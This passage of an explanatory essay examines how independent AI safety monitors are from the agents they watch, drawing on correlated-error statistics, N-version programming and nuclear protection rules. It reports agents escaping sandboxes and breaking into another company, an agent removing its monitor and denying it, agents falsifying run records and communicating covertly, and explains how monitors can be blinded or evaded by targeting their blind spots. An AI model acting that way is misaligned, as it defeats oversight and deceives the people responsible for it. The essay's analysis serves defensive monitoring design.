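# Independent control of AI safety monitoring, and how to test the claim that a system has become more secure

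## What a safety monitor is and how it can depend on the system it watches

A safety monitor watches an AI system at work and reports or stops harmful behaviour. It includes the software that reads the system's output, the computers that run this software, and the people who respond to its alarms. Monitors matter most for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents write and run code, open files and send requests over a network, often for hours, without a person checking each step. Another AI model often checks the steps instead. Whether this arrangement can be trusted depends largely on how independent the monitor is of the agent and of the company that runs both.

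The *watched system* is the AI model together with its tools and surroundings, including the files it can open, the passwords it holds and the machines it can reach. A narrower definition would be a mistake. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces many failures of complex systems to defining the system too narrowly, as the mechanism and its immediate users, and leaving out the wider technical and social setting. For example, a command to delete a folder doesn't show by itself whether it will harmlessly clear a scratch disk or destroy a customer database. The *operator* is the organisation that builds or runs the watched system.

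*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a task layer and an oversight layer, each with its own technology, people and organisation. In its hospital example, the task layer includes an AI tool that marks suspect regions on a head scan and emergency doctors who act on them. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses using software that records them. One hospital would normally employ both the doctors and the radiologist, so separating the layers leaves open how freely the radiologist can report bad news.

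*Alignment-relevant monitoring* is monitoring meant to show whether an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Operators also watch for crashes, slow replies and customers who misuse the product, but much of this monitoring has nothing to do with alignment. An agent can finish every task on time and still have deleted a test that its code could not pass. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with training for alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) and mechanisms that block an action outright.

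Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that changes the company's code, runs tests and can reach its servers. The monitor that reads the agent's logs is a model from the same family, runs on the same computing cluster and misses 10% of harmful actions. The staff responsible for the monitor report to the head of product, whose job is to get the agent's work shipped. This setup is plausible because it is roughly the cheapest one available to the company, which already had the model, the cluster and the manager.

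### Observing, deciding and intervening

A monitor has to observe, decide and intervene, and it can do one of these well and another badly. Observing means collecting a record of what the watched system did. Deciding means judging whether anything in the record calls for action, and intervening means taking that action or getting someone else to take it.

An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separated observing from deciding. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a monitor read transcripts of agents working on tasks that would take a person between two minutes and four hours, and estimated the probability that each run deserved a flag. The researchers then set the threshold for flagging so that the monitor flagged 5% of the innocent runs.

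Any such threshold fixes two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate without giving the monitor any new information. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every action would have a miss rate of zero. Even a small false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. At 5%, 100,000 harmless runs produce 5,000 alarms. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many alarms the staff can handle, and in the coding-agent company that could well be the head of product.

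OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company handles the load in layers. Lightweight classifiers called activation probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads what the agent wrote and did, an investigating agent looks into whatever the reviewer flags, and people respond to serious cases. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms, and it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes clear. The sample is a sensible precaution because it gives OpenAI some idea of what the probes miss.

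Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the model. Gaube and colleagues point out that it requires both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to take it. They warn that a bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, in which a model found a way to the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI, its monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company afterwards decided to pause its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to strengthen its safeguards.

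In the coding-agent company, the monitor depends on the side it watches at every step. It can check only what reaches the logs, it uses a model closely related to the agent to evaluate them, and its staff may need the head of product's consent to delay a release.

### The reference monitor

The requirement that a monitor withstand the system it watches goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs for it. The study described how a hostile user could change the operating system and so bypass or suspend its security controls. The designers had built those controls to contain accidents because they had never expected anyone to attack the machine on purpose.

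Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, argued that a shared computer could survive its users' faulty programs and still be open to deliberate attack. People easily mistook protection against accidents for security, because every shared computer of the time had to survive such programs. These systems gave limited protection against accidental violations and almost none against deliberate ones. The operating system of the Honeywell 6000 series, for example, had major flaws that let an ordinary programmer subvert its controls.

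His remedy was the reference monitor, a concept for which the security firm behind Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent* still honours him. A reference monitor stands between every program and every file or device, and it checks each attempt at access against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked: no route to the data goes round it.
- It is tamper-proof: the programs that it checks cannot change it.
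- It is small enough to verify: people can analyse and test it completely.

These requirements also apply to AI monitors, though not perfectly. A reference monitor makes a narrow decision, such as whether a user may open a file, before the action happens. The monitor in the coding-agent company has to judge whether a code change is harmful, which it can't determine by checking a list, and it often does so after the change has been made.

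For an AI monitor, "always invoked" is a question of coverage, meaning how much of the system's activity is monitored. In October 2026, METR published Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a three-week review that found gaps in coverage and a number of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

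*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the evaluators' estimate that between 75% and 94% of the agent activity of OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. Suppose the coding-agent company had the same coverage, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it sees. If it sees 94% of them, it catches about 85% and misses about 15%. If it sees 75%, it catches 67.5% and misses almost a third. The true miss rate could therefore be about three times the 10% measured on the logs. This calculation assumes that harmful actions are as common in unmonitored work as in monitored work. That may be true of accidental harm but need not be true of an agent that acts on purpose, which is Anderson's distinction between accident and attack.

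An AI monitor is not tamper-proof if the agent it watches, or the operator, can access it. Constantin mentions an earlier report that an agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

"Small enough to verify" is the hardest requirement to meet, and a monitor that is itself a large AI model falls far short of it. Developers shape such a model's behaviour experimentally, through training, and its inner workings are too opaque for the thorough understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby think high assurance needs. Engineers typically aim for fewer than one failure in a billion demands in critical computer-controlled systems, while the monitor in the example fails once in ten. Simple, conventionally engineered guards would be easier to trust, but many tasks need a guard that can perceive what is going on, which requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose a hierarchy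 in which simpler or differently built guards watch the AI guards, down to components that engineers can assure by conventional methods. For the coding-agent company, this would suggest using a model to judge code and keeping the parts that record the logs and stop the agent small and simple.

### Three kinds of independence

Anderson's requirements apply to a mechanism. A monitor made up of software, machines and people can depend on the watched system and its operator in more ways than he had to consider, including through its staff's pay and management.

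*Independence of failure* means that the monitor is no more likely to miss a fault because the watched system committed or missed it. The monitor should be equally likely to miss a harmful change whether or not the agent's own checks also missed it. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of all harmful changes but 40% of those that the agent had checked and passed. It is then least reliable when it is the only safeguard left. Two models from the same family can be expected to share blind spots, but how many they share has to be measured.

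*Independence of control* means that neither the watched system nor its operator can alter, blind, starve or switch off the monitor unnoticed. Altering a monitor means changing its instructions or its threshold, and blinding it means cutting off the logs it reads. Starving it means reducing its staff so that unread alarms pile up, which is the hardest to see from outside because the monitor keeps running. No design can stop an operator from switching off a monitor in its own building, but a design can ensure that somebody else finds out.

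*Independence of interest* means that the people who run the monitor gain nothing when it raises no alarm. In the coding-agent company, every alarm may delay a release, and the staff who run the monitor report to the person who wants the release. This conflict can do damage without anyone lying, for example if staff leave a doubtful alarm until Monday or raise the alarm threshold a little each quarter because there are "too many false positives".

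A monitor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Suppose a regulator pays an outside auditor, who works on its own machines from a copy of the logs that the operator cannot tamper with, but who reads them with a copy of the operator's model. Although the auditor has no reason to keep quiet and nobody can silence it, it will still tend to overlook what the agent overlooked.

An in-house team can be in the opposite position. It might buy a monitoring tool from a different developer, whose model learned from different data and makes different mistakes. This removes many of the blind spots the monitor would otherwise share with the system it watches. But the team's bonuses rise with the product's sales, so it gains from not reporting problems, and its managers can cut its budget without telling anyone.

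Suppose a trained, honest human reviewer receives a generous fixed fee regardless of what she reports. She still depends on the operator if she reads logs from a server on which the operator can delete lines, because she can't report an entry that was deleted before she saw it.

Most real arrangements are mixed, including the review of OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The two evaluators, Rein and Kaufman, could see the internal code and the monitor's configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Neither worked for OpenAI, which counts in favour of their independence of interest, although any reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften criticism.

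OpenAI kept control over parts of the review. The two evaluators worked on devices that OpenAI had issued, with an escort on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The evaluators still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the review was not a formality, but outside readers have to trust that the summary is complete.

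### Two claims to keep apart

People often offer the claim "this monitor is independent" as evidence for the claim "this design is more secure", or the other way round. Independence describes the monitor's relationship to the watched system and the operator. Much of it can be checked by asking who trained which model, who holds which passwords and who pays whom, but finding out whether the monitor and the system fail independently also requires measurement. The security claim is about what happens under threat, and it has no clear meaning until someone names the threat and the baseline design.

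A monitoring design can become more secure without becoming more independent. If the coding-agent company improved its monitor so that it missed 4% of harmful actions instead of 10%, at the same coverage and with no new weakness, less harm would get through, but the model family, the cluster and the head of product would not change. OpenAI has made this kind of improvement. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted environment during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later ran its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the incident, and The Tribune reports that it produced a warning about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is good evidence that the new design improves on the old one for that kind of incident, but it is no evidence of independence, since OpenAI built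 the monitor, ran the test and knew beforehand how the incident had gone.

A monitor can also become more independent and less effective. Suppose the coding-agent company hands its monitoring to an outside firm with its own model, its own machines and no stake in the product. Each night the firm receives an extract of the logs, which the operator cannot alter unnoticed, but working from this extract it misses 30% of harmful actions. The new monitor is independent in every sense defined above, but it misses three times as many of the harmful actions an agent takes by mistake as the old monitor did.

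Attacking a system is a better way to show that it has flaws than to show that it has become more secure. Anderson discussed the "tiger teams" that tested military computers by attacking them. Every team he knew of had got in, which proved that a flaw existed. But he wrote that a failed attack would give "no basis for asserting that a system is secure", because the result depended so heavily on the team's skill.

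## When the monitor and the system fail together

A mistake by an AI agent usually has to get past two checks before it does harm. The agent reviews its own work, for example by running tests on the code it has changed, and the monitor then reads what the agent did. How often a mistake gets past both checks depends on their individual miss rates and on how strongly their misses are correlated.

### The chance of a joint miss

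Call the miss rate of the agent's own check pA and that of the monitor pB. If the two miss independently, the chance that both miss the same fault is pA × pB. The difference between the true chance and this product is the covariance of the misses. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(pA(1 − pA)) and √(pB(1 − pB)), gives the correlation ρ. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Rearranging that definition gives the joint miss:

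P(both miss) = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

Suppose both checks in the coding-agent company miss 10% of faults. The first term is then 1% and the square root is 9%. If the misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both checks. At a correlation of 0.44, about 5% do (1% plus 0.44 times 9%). If the misses always coincide, 10% do, as many as would without the monitor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive the 0.44 correlation from a study of AI judges described below.

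Dividing the joint miss rate by pA gives the monitor's miss rate on the faults that the agent has missed. This is 10% if the two miss faults independently, but 50% if the correlation is 0.44. At that correlation, a monitor that catches 90% of faults when tested alone would catch only half of the faults the agent misses, which are the ones the company needs it to catch. In the earlier example, the monitor misses 10% of all harmful changes but 40% of those the agent has passed. If the agent's own check also misses 10%, the correlation in that example is one third.

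### Shared causes and the effective number of reviewers

In reliability engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes two supposedly separate parts fail together. The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with another component.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to an AI system and its auditor. In their model, a shared cause makes both parties miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each party misses it independently with probability q. Each party's miss rate is p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and the beta factor is γ/p. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, γ is about 4.6% and the beta factor is about 0.46. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the beta factors expected under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 are roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design.

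In this model, γ is a floor on the joint miss, however many similar monitors are added. If the coding-agent company added a second monitor from the same model family, the share of faults that get past everything would fall from 5% to about 4.7%, and further monitors would barely lower it. A single monitor with no shared causes would bring it down to 1%. But 4.6% is the highest floor that fits the numbers. The same correlation can arise even if no fault is certain to get past every similar monitor, and adding monitors would then help more.

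The *effective number of independent reviewers* expresses the same loss for a whole panel. Averaging the verdicts of n independent reviewers divides the variance of a single verdict by n. Correlation makes the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth no more than two. The table shows what different correlations mean when every reviewer misses 10%.

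| Correlation | Both of two checks miss | Monitor's miss rate on what the agent missed | Effective reviewers in a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% | 3 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1 |

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

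Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

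Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of these. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that 127 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, about a tenth of the number observed.

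Copying is an unlikely explanation, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and thought the specification was sound.

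The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Even so, the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. The original paper concluded only that such a system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and did not dismiss the method.

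*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone, and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs. Each group's joint failures are included in the 429, so almost exactly the same inputs must have made programs fail in all three languages.

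Redundancy still helped. In the million cases, the average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed 131 times, about a third as often. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once.

### Why separate work fails in the same places

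Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical account of failures like these. It centres on a function that describes how prone programmers are to make faults that cause separate programs to fail together. In its simplest form, the function gives each input a difficulty d, which is the chance that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on that input. Two programmers who never meet will both fail on it with probability d². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

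P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true of real work. Separate programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when they share no code and their authors work separately.

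The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose one in ten harmful code changes is subtle and the rest are plain, and a reviewer misses 55% of the subtle changes and 5% of the plain ones. The average miss rate is 10%. Two such reviewers both miss about 30% of the subtle changes and 0.25% of the plain ones, or 3.25% of all harmful changes. Their misses have a correlation of 0.25, though no shared component caused it.

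Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the account to programs that teams write by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. Suppose the second reviewer also struggles with a tenth of the changes, but a different tenth. The two reviewers then both miss 0.75% of all changes, less than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Different methods can therefore make joint failures rarer than they would be under independence, but only if different things are hard for each method.

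Having no shared parts is therefore weak evidence that a monitor and a system fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of extremely reliable software. But a monitor that misses one fault in ten fails often enough for us to study whether its failures are independent of the system's.

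### Errors that language models share

There is more reason to expect shared errors from AI models than from students, because many models learned from overlapping data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

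These percentages can't be used directly in the joint-miss formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often that happened. They matter for a monitor that checks work against its own answer, since it will approve a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider.

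Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark free-text answers by other models. A larger Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those by a Llama model that did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. All nine markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend holds, monitors and agents will become less independent of each other as they improve.

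In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly different models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

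Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce their correlation, which averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. When the task was instead to choose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44, the same figure that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated from nine judges being equivalent to two independent votes.

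This result can't be explained mainly by ambiguous sentence pairs, on which the models may reasonably have disagreed with the crowd in the same way. Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. By Kohli's rough estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six. A human reviewer may therefore add something that a further model from another company does not.

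*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, even though they came from three companies. Five smaller, openly available models were much less accurate, but a bank of ten judges built from them had an error correlation of only 0.21 and was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

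Difficulty explains part of this, though it is harder to measure than the two-reviewer example suggests. When Hossain and colleagues corrected for how hard each item was for the smaller models, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on the main test set. The leading models may share hard cases that are not especially hard for weaker models. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which difficulty depends on who does the work.

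A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which a group of judges with the same bias decided the vote. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. The cases were artificial and don't show how common the pattern is, but an operator who reports only the average correlation could overlook it.

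These experiments compared models on questions and judging tasks. None compared an agent's misses with those of its monitor, so the correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 are only a rough guide to what the coding-agent company should expect. Still, they give it no reason to assume a correlation near zero, whether it uses a monitor from the same model family or buys one from a competitor.

### How a better system can weaken its monitor

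A measured miss rate can also go out of date when only the watched system changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied this in a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove, and a separate monitor watched for obstacles and braked in an emergency. The monitor used no machine learning and took its data from a different sensor, which is a good deal of separation by the coding-agent company's standards.

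Researchers saved the driving network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips, with and without the monitor. In light traffic without the monitor, the second version would have crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. Between those two versions, the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. The network had learned to avoid many of the dangers that the monitor handled well, so more of the remaining dangers, as a share, were kinds that the monitor could not handle.

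The car's crash rate is the network's crash rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate. In light traffic the two changes nearly cancelled out, and the car's crash rate went from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it. Combining the new network's crash rate with the old monitor's success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

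The car still drove very badly, and the simulation did not allow the monitor to cause accidents by braking needlessly. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. The monitor also prevented crashes with every version, so removing it would have been a mistake.

An operator of AI agents could see the same effect after any model update. Suppose the coding-agent company's old agent made 100 harmful changes a month and the monitor missed 10% of them, so 10 got through. The new agent makes only 60, but they are subtler and the monitor misses 20%, so 12 get through. Tests of the agent alone would show a large improvement, and the company's records would still list the unchanged monitor's miss rate as 10%. The company therefore has to test the new agent and the monitor together.

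### When a weaker monitor adds more

A monitor that performs worse alone can be the better addition if it shares fewer errors with the agent's own check. In the coding-agent company, the monitor from the agent's own family misses 10% of faults. Its misses have a correlation of 0.44 with those of the agent's check, so about 5% of faults get past both. If a less capable monitor missed 30% of faults but its misses were unrelated to the agent's, only 3% would get past both. The weaker monitor would remain the better addition as long as its correlation with the agent's check stayed below about 0.14.

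Measurements by Hossain and colleagues allow a rough check with real models. The leading judges were wrong about 11% of the time and the smaller ones about 34%. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, but only at 0.07 between a leading judge and a smaller one. According to the joint-miss formula, two leading judges would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a leading judge and a smaller one on about 4.8%. The smaller judge would therefore be a slightly better second check on a leading judge, even though it makes about three times as many errors.

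Goel and colleagues saw something similar when they trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones. Across 15 tasks, the stronger models gained most on those where the two made different mistakes. A weaker model's labels evidently contain some information that a stronger model lacks.

The drawback is that a person would have to settle each disagreement. Two leading judges would give different verdicts on about 11% of items, and the mixed pair on about 35%. Weak reviewers can also outvote a strong one that is right. The three leading judges from different companies reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a panel of eleven that included the smaller models reached 91.5%. On a second, harder set of questions, however, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A weaker monitor is therefore easier to justify as an extra source of alarms than as an equal vote, provided staff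 can handle the false alarms.

### A system that chooses its moment

All these calculations assume that faults are accidental and that the tests contain the same mix of faults as real work. An agent that misbehaves on purpose breaks both assumptions. It won't stop a harmful action it intends, so there is no second check and pA is in effect 100%. It may also choose when to misbehave, and the average miss rate is then a poor guide to the risk.

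In the example with subtle and plain changes, the reviewer missed 10% on average. If an agent made only subtle harmful changes, the reviewer would miss 55% of them. If the agent could act outside the monitor's view, the miss rate would be 100%. To benefit, the agent would need only some idea of which actions are hard to judge, not perfect knowledge of the monitor, and a model from the monitor's own family may have a better idea than most. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the related point about audits that if an adversary can attack whichever part is weakest, any average over the parts overstates the protection.

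Using monitors with different weaknesses becomes more valuable under this threat. Two reviewers who struggle with the same tenth of the changes both miss 3.25% on average, but 30% when the agent keeps to that tenth. If they struggle with different tenths, they both miss 0.75% on average and 2.75% at worst. Sharing a weakness therefore raises the rate at which both miss about fourfold for accidents and elevenfold for an agent that chooses the changes they are most likely to miss. These figures depend on testers having found the hard cases and included them in the tests. A kind of harmful action that both monitors miss and no tester has thought of would not affect the measured averages.

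## Physical and technical separation

A monitor can make different mistakes from the agent it watches and still fail along with it if both read the same log or run on the same machine. An assessor can find these shared parts without statistics, by checking network diagrams, password lists and invoices. Separating everything would be expensive, and some sharing does little harm, so the assessor also has to work out what harm each shared part could allow.

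### What a monitor can share

The *data path* is the route from an event to the monitor. A coding agent has no ordinary sensors, so software records its commands, file changes and network requests instead. If that software runs inside the agent's own environment, the monitor may receive records that the agent has altered. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the OpenAI tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried out ways to falsify records of what they had run.

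Running an agent and its monitor on the same host (the machine a program runs on) or power supply is often less serious than it looks. A power cut that stops both leaves no running agent to monitor. The dangerous failure is one that stops the monitor but not the agent, for example when a machine runs short of memory and shuts down the monitor to free some. A shared host matters more during an attack, because anyone who takes over the machine controls both programs.

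On a shared network, the agent's traffic can crowd out the monitor's. Lu and Bengio report that in July 2026 heavy agent activity brought down a service at OpenAI that isolated test environments used to install software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had also been using the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

*Credentials and write access* determine who can change the monitor. If an administrator uses one password for the agent's machines and the monitor's, anyone who steals it can get into both. The *update channel* is a less visible way to change the monitor. If the coding-agent company keeps the monitor's code in the repository where the agent works, the agent could weaken the monitor during unrelated cleanup. Comparing version numbers may not reveal this. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a package can load a reduced set of rules under an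 unchanged name and version, so an assessor has to check the running configuration.

Anyone who can delete from the *log storage* can destroy evidence, even by accident. OpenAI erased the agents' original messages when it rebuilt the failed package service. Some of its staff had noticed unauthorised communication in May, but nobody yet understood how much it mattered.

The *means of stopping the system* is easy to forget because it is rarely needed. A stop command that passes through the agent's own software works only while that software works, and it may not stop everything the agent has started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a task or started a program that keeps running. Further work could even start because the agent has stopped responding. Lu therefore proposes that the shutdown controller keep its own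 list of everything each agent has started, where the agents cannot change it.

### Protection and control in nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor has a control system, which holds it at the desired power, and a protection system, which shuts it down when a measurement passes a safety limit. The protection system corresponds roughly to an AI safety monitor. Both systems may need the same temperature reading, so engineers have to decide whether the two systems can share a sensor.

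The US Code of Federal Regulations includes the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Under Criterion 22, natural phenomena, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accident conditions must not disable redundant channels to the point where protection is lost, unless the designer can justify the design on another defined basis. Designers must also use different kinds of components and different principles of operation as far as practical.

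Criterion 24 covers faults that pass between the control and protection systems. The two may share a part only if the protection system still meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence when that part fails or is taken out of service. It must also meet them when a control component fails. Suppose a plant needs three working temperature channels to meet those requirements. The control system may share one if the plant has four, but not if it has only three. The coding-agent company has a single log, which its engineers use to run the product and its monitor uses to check the agent. If that log failed, all monitoring would stop, so the design would fail the criterion.

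The introduction to the criteria states that they are unfinished. It lists several open matters, including "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", which are common-cause failures.

One example is the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. A worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle ignited a temporary polyurethane seal, according to *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC reported in an April 1975 bulletin that workers had broken open the original seal to install extra cables for a design change.

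The fire began in the cable room directly below the control room for Units 1 and 2. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that it damaged power and control cables for safety systems and their backups. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. The operators kept both cores cool by other means.

The backups were separate machines, but their cables ran close enough to those of the main systems for one fire to reach both. A federal guide to the physical independence of electrical systems had come out in February 1974, thirteen months before the fire. More specific rules followed in 1980. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* describes how they required owners to assume a fire in each room or area in turn and show that at least one system able to cool the core would survive. An assessor can do the same for an AI company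 by assuming the loss of each account, machine and shared service in turn.

### From accidents to attacks

Distance and walls are a good defence against fire because it spreads to what is near it, but an intruder can cross any distance by following connections. The causes listed in Criterion 22 include earthquakes, maintenance and accidents but not attackers. Anderson found the same gap in the shared computers of his time.

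In 2017 intruders used malicious software now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the equipment that ran the process and were designed to shut the plant down safely if conditions became dangerous. But engineers needed a way to program them, and the intruders took over a computer that could do this, which gave them access to the controllers despite the separate hardware.

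The plant's owner found out because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as their designers had intended. Criterion 23 similarly requires a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or someone disconnects it. Many software monitors, by contrast, raise no alarms when they fail, so from the outside a failed monitor looks the same as a working one with nothing to report.

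### How nuclear inspectors share equipment

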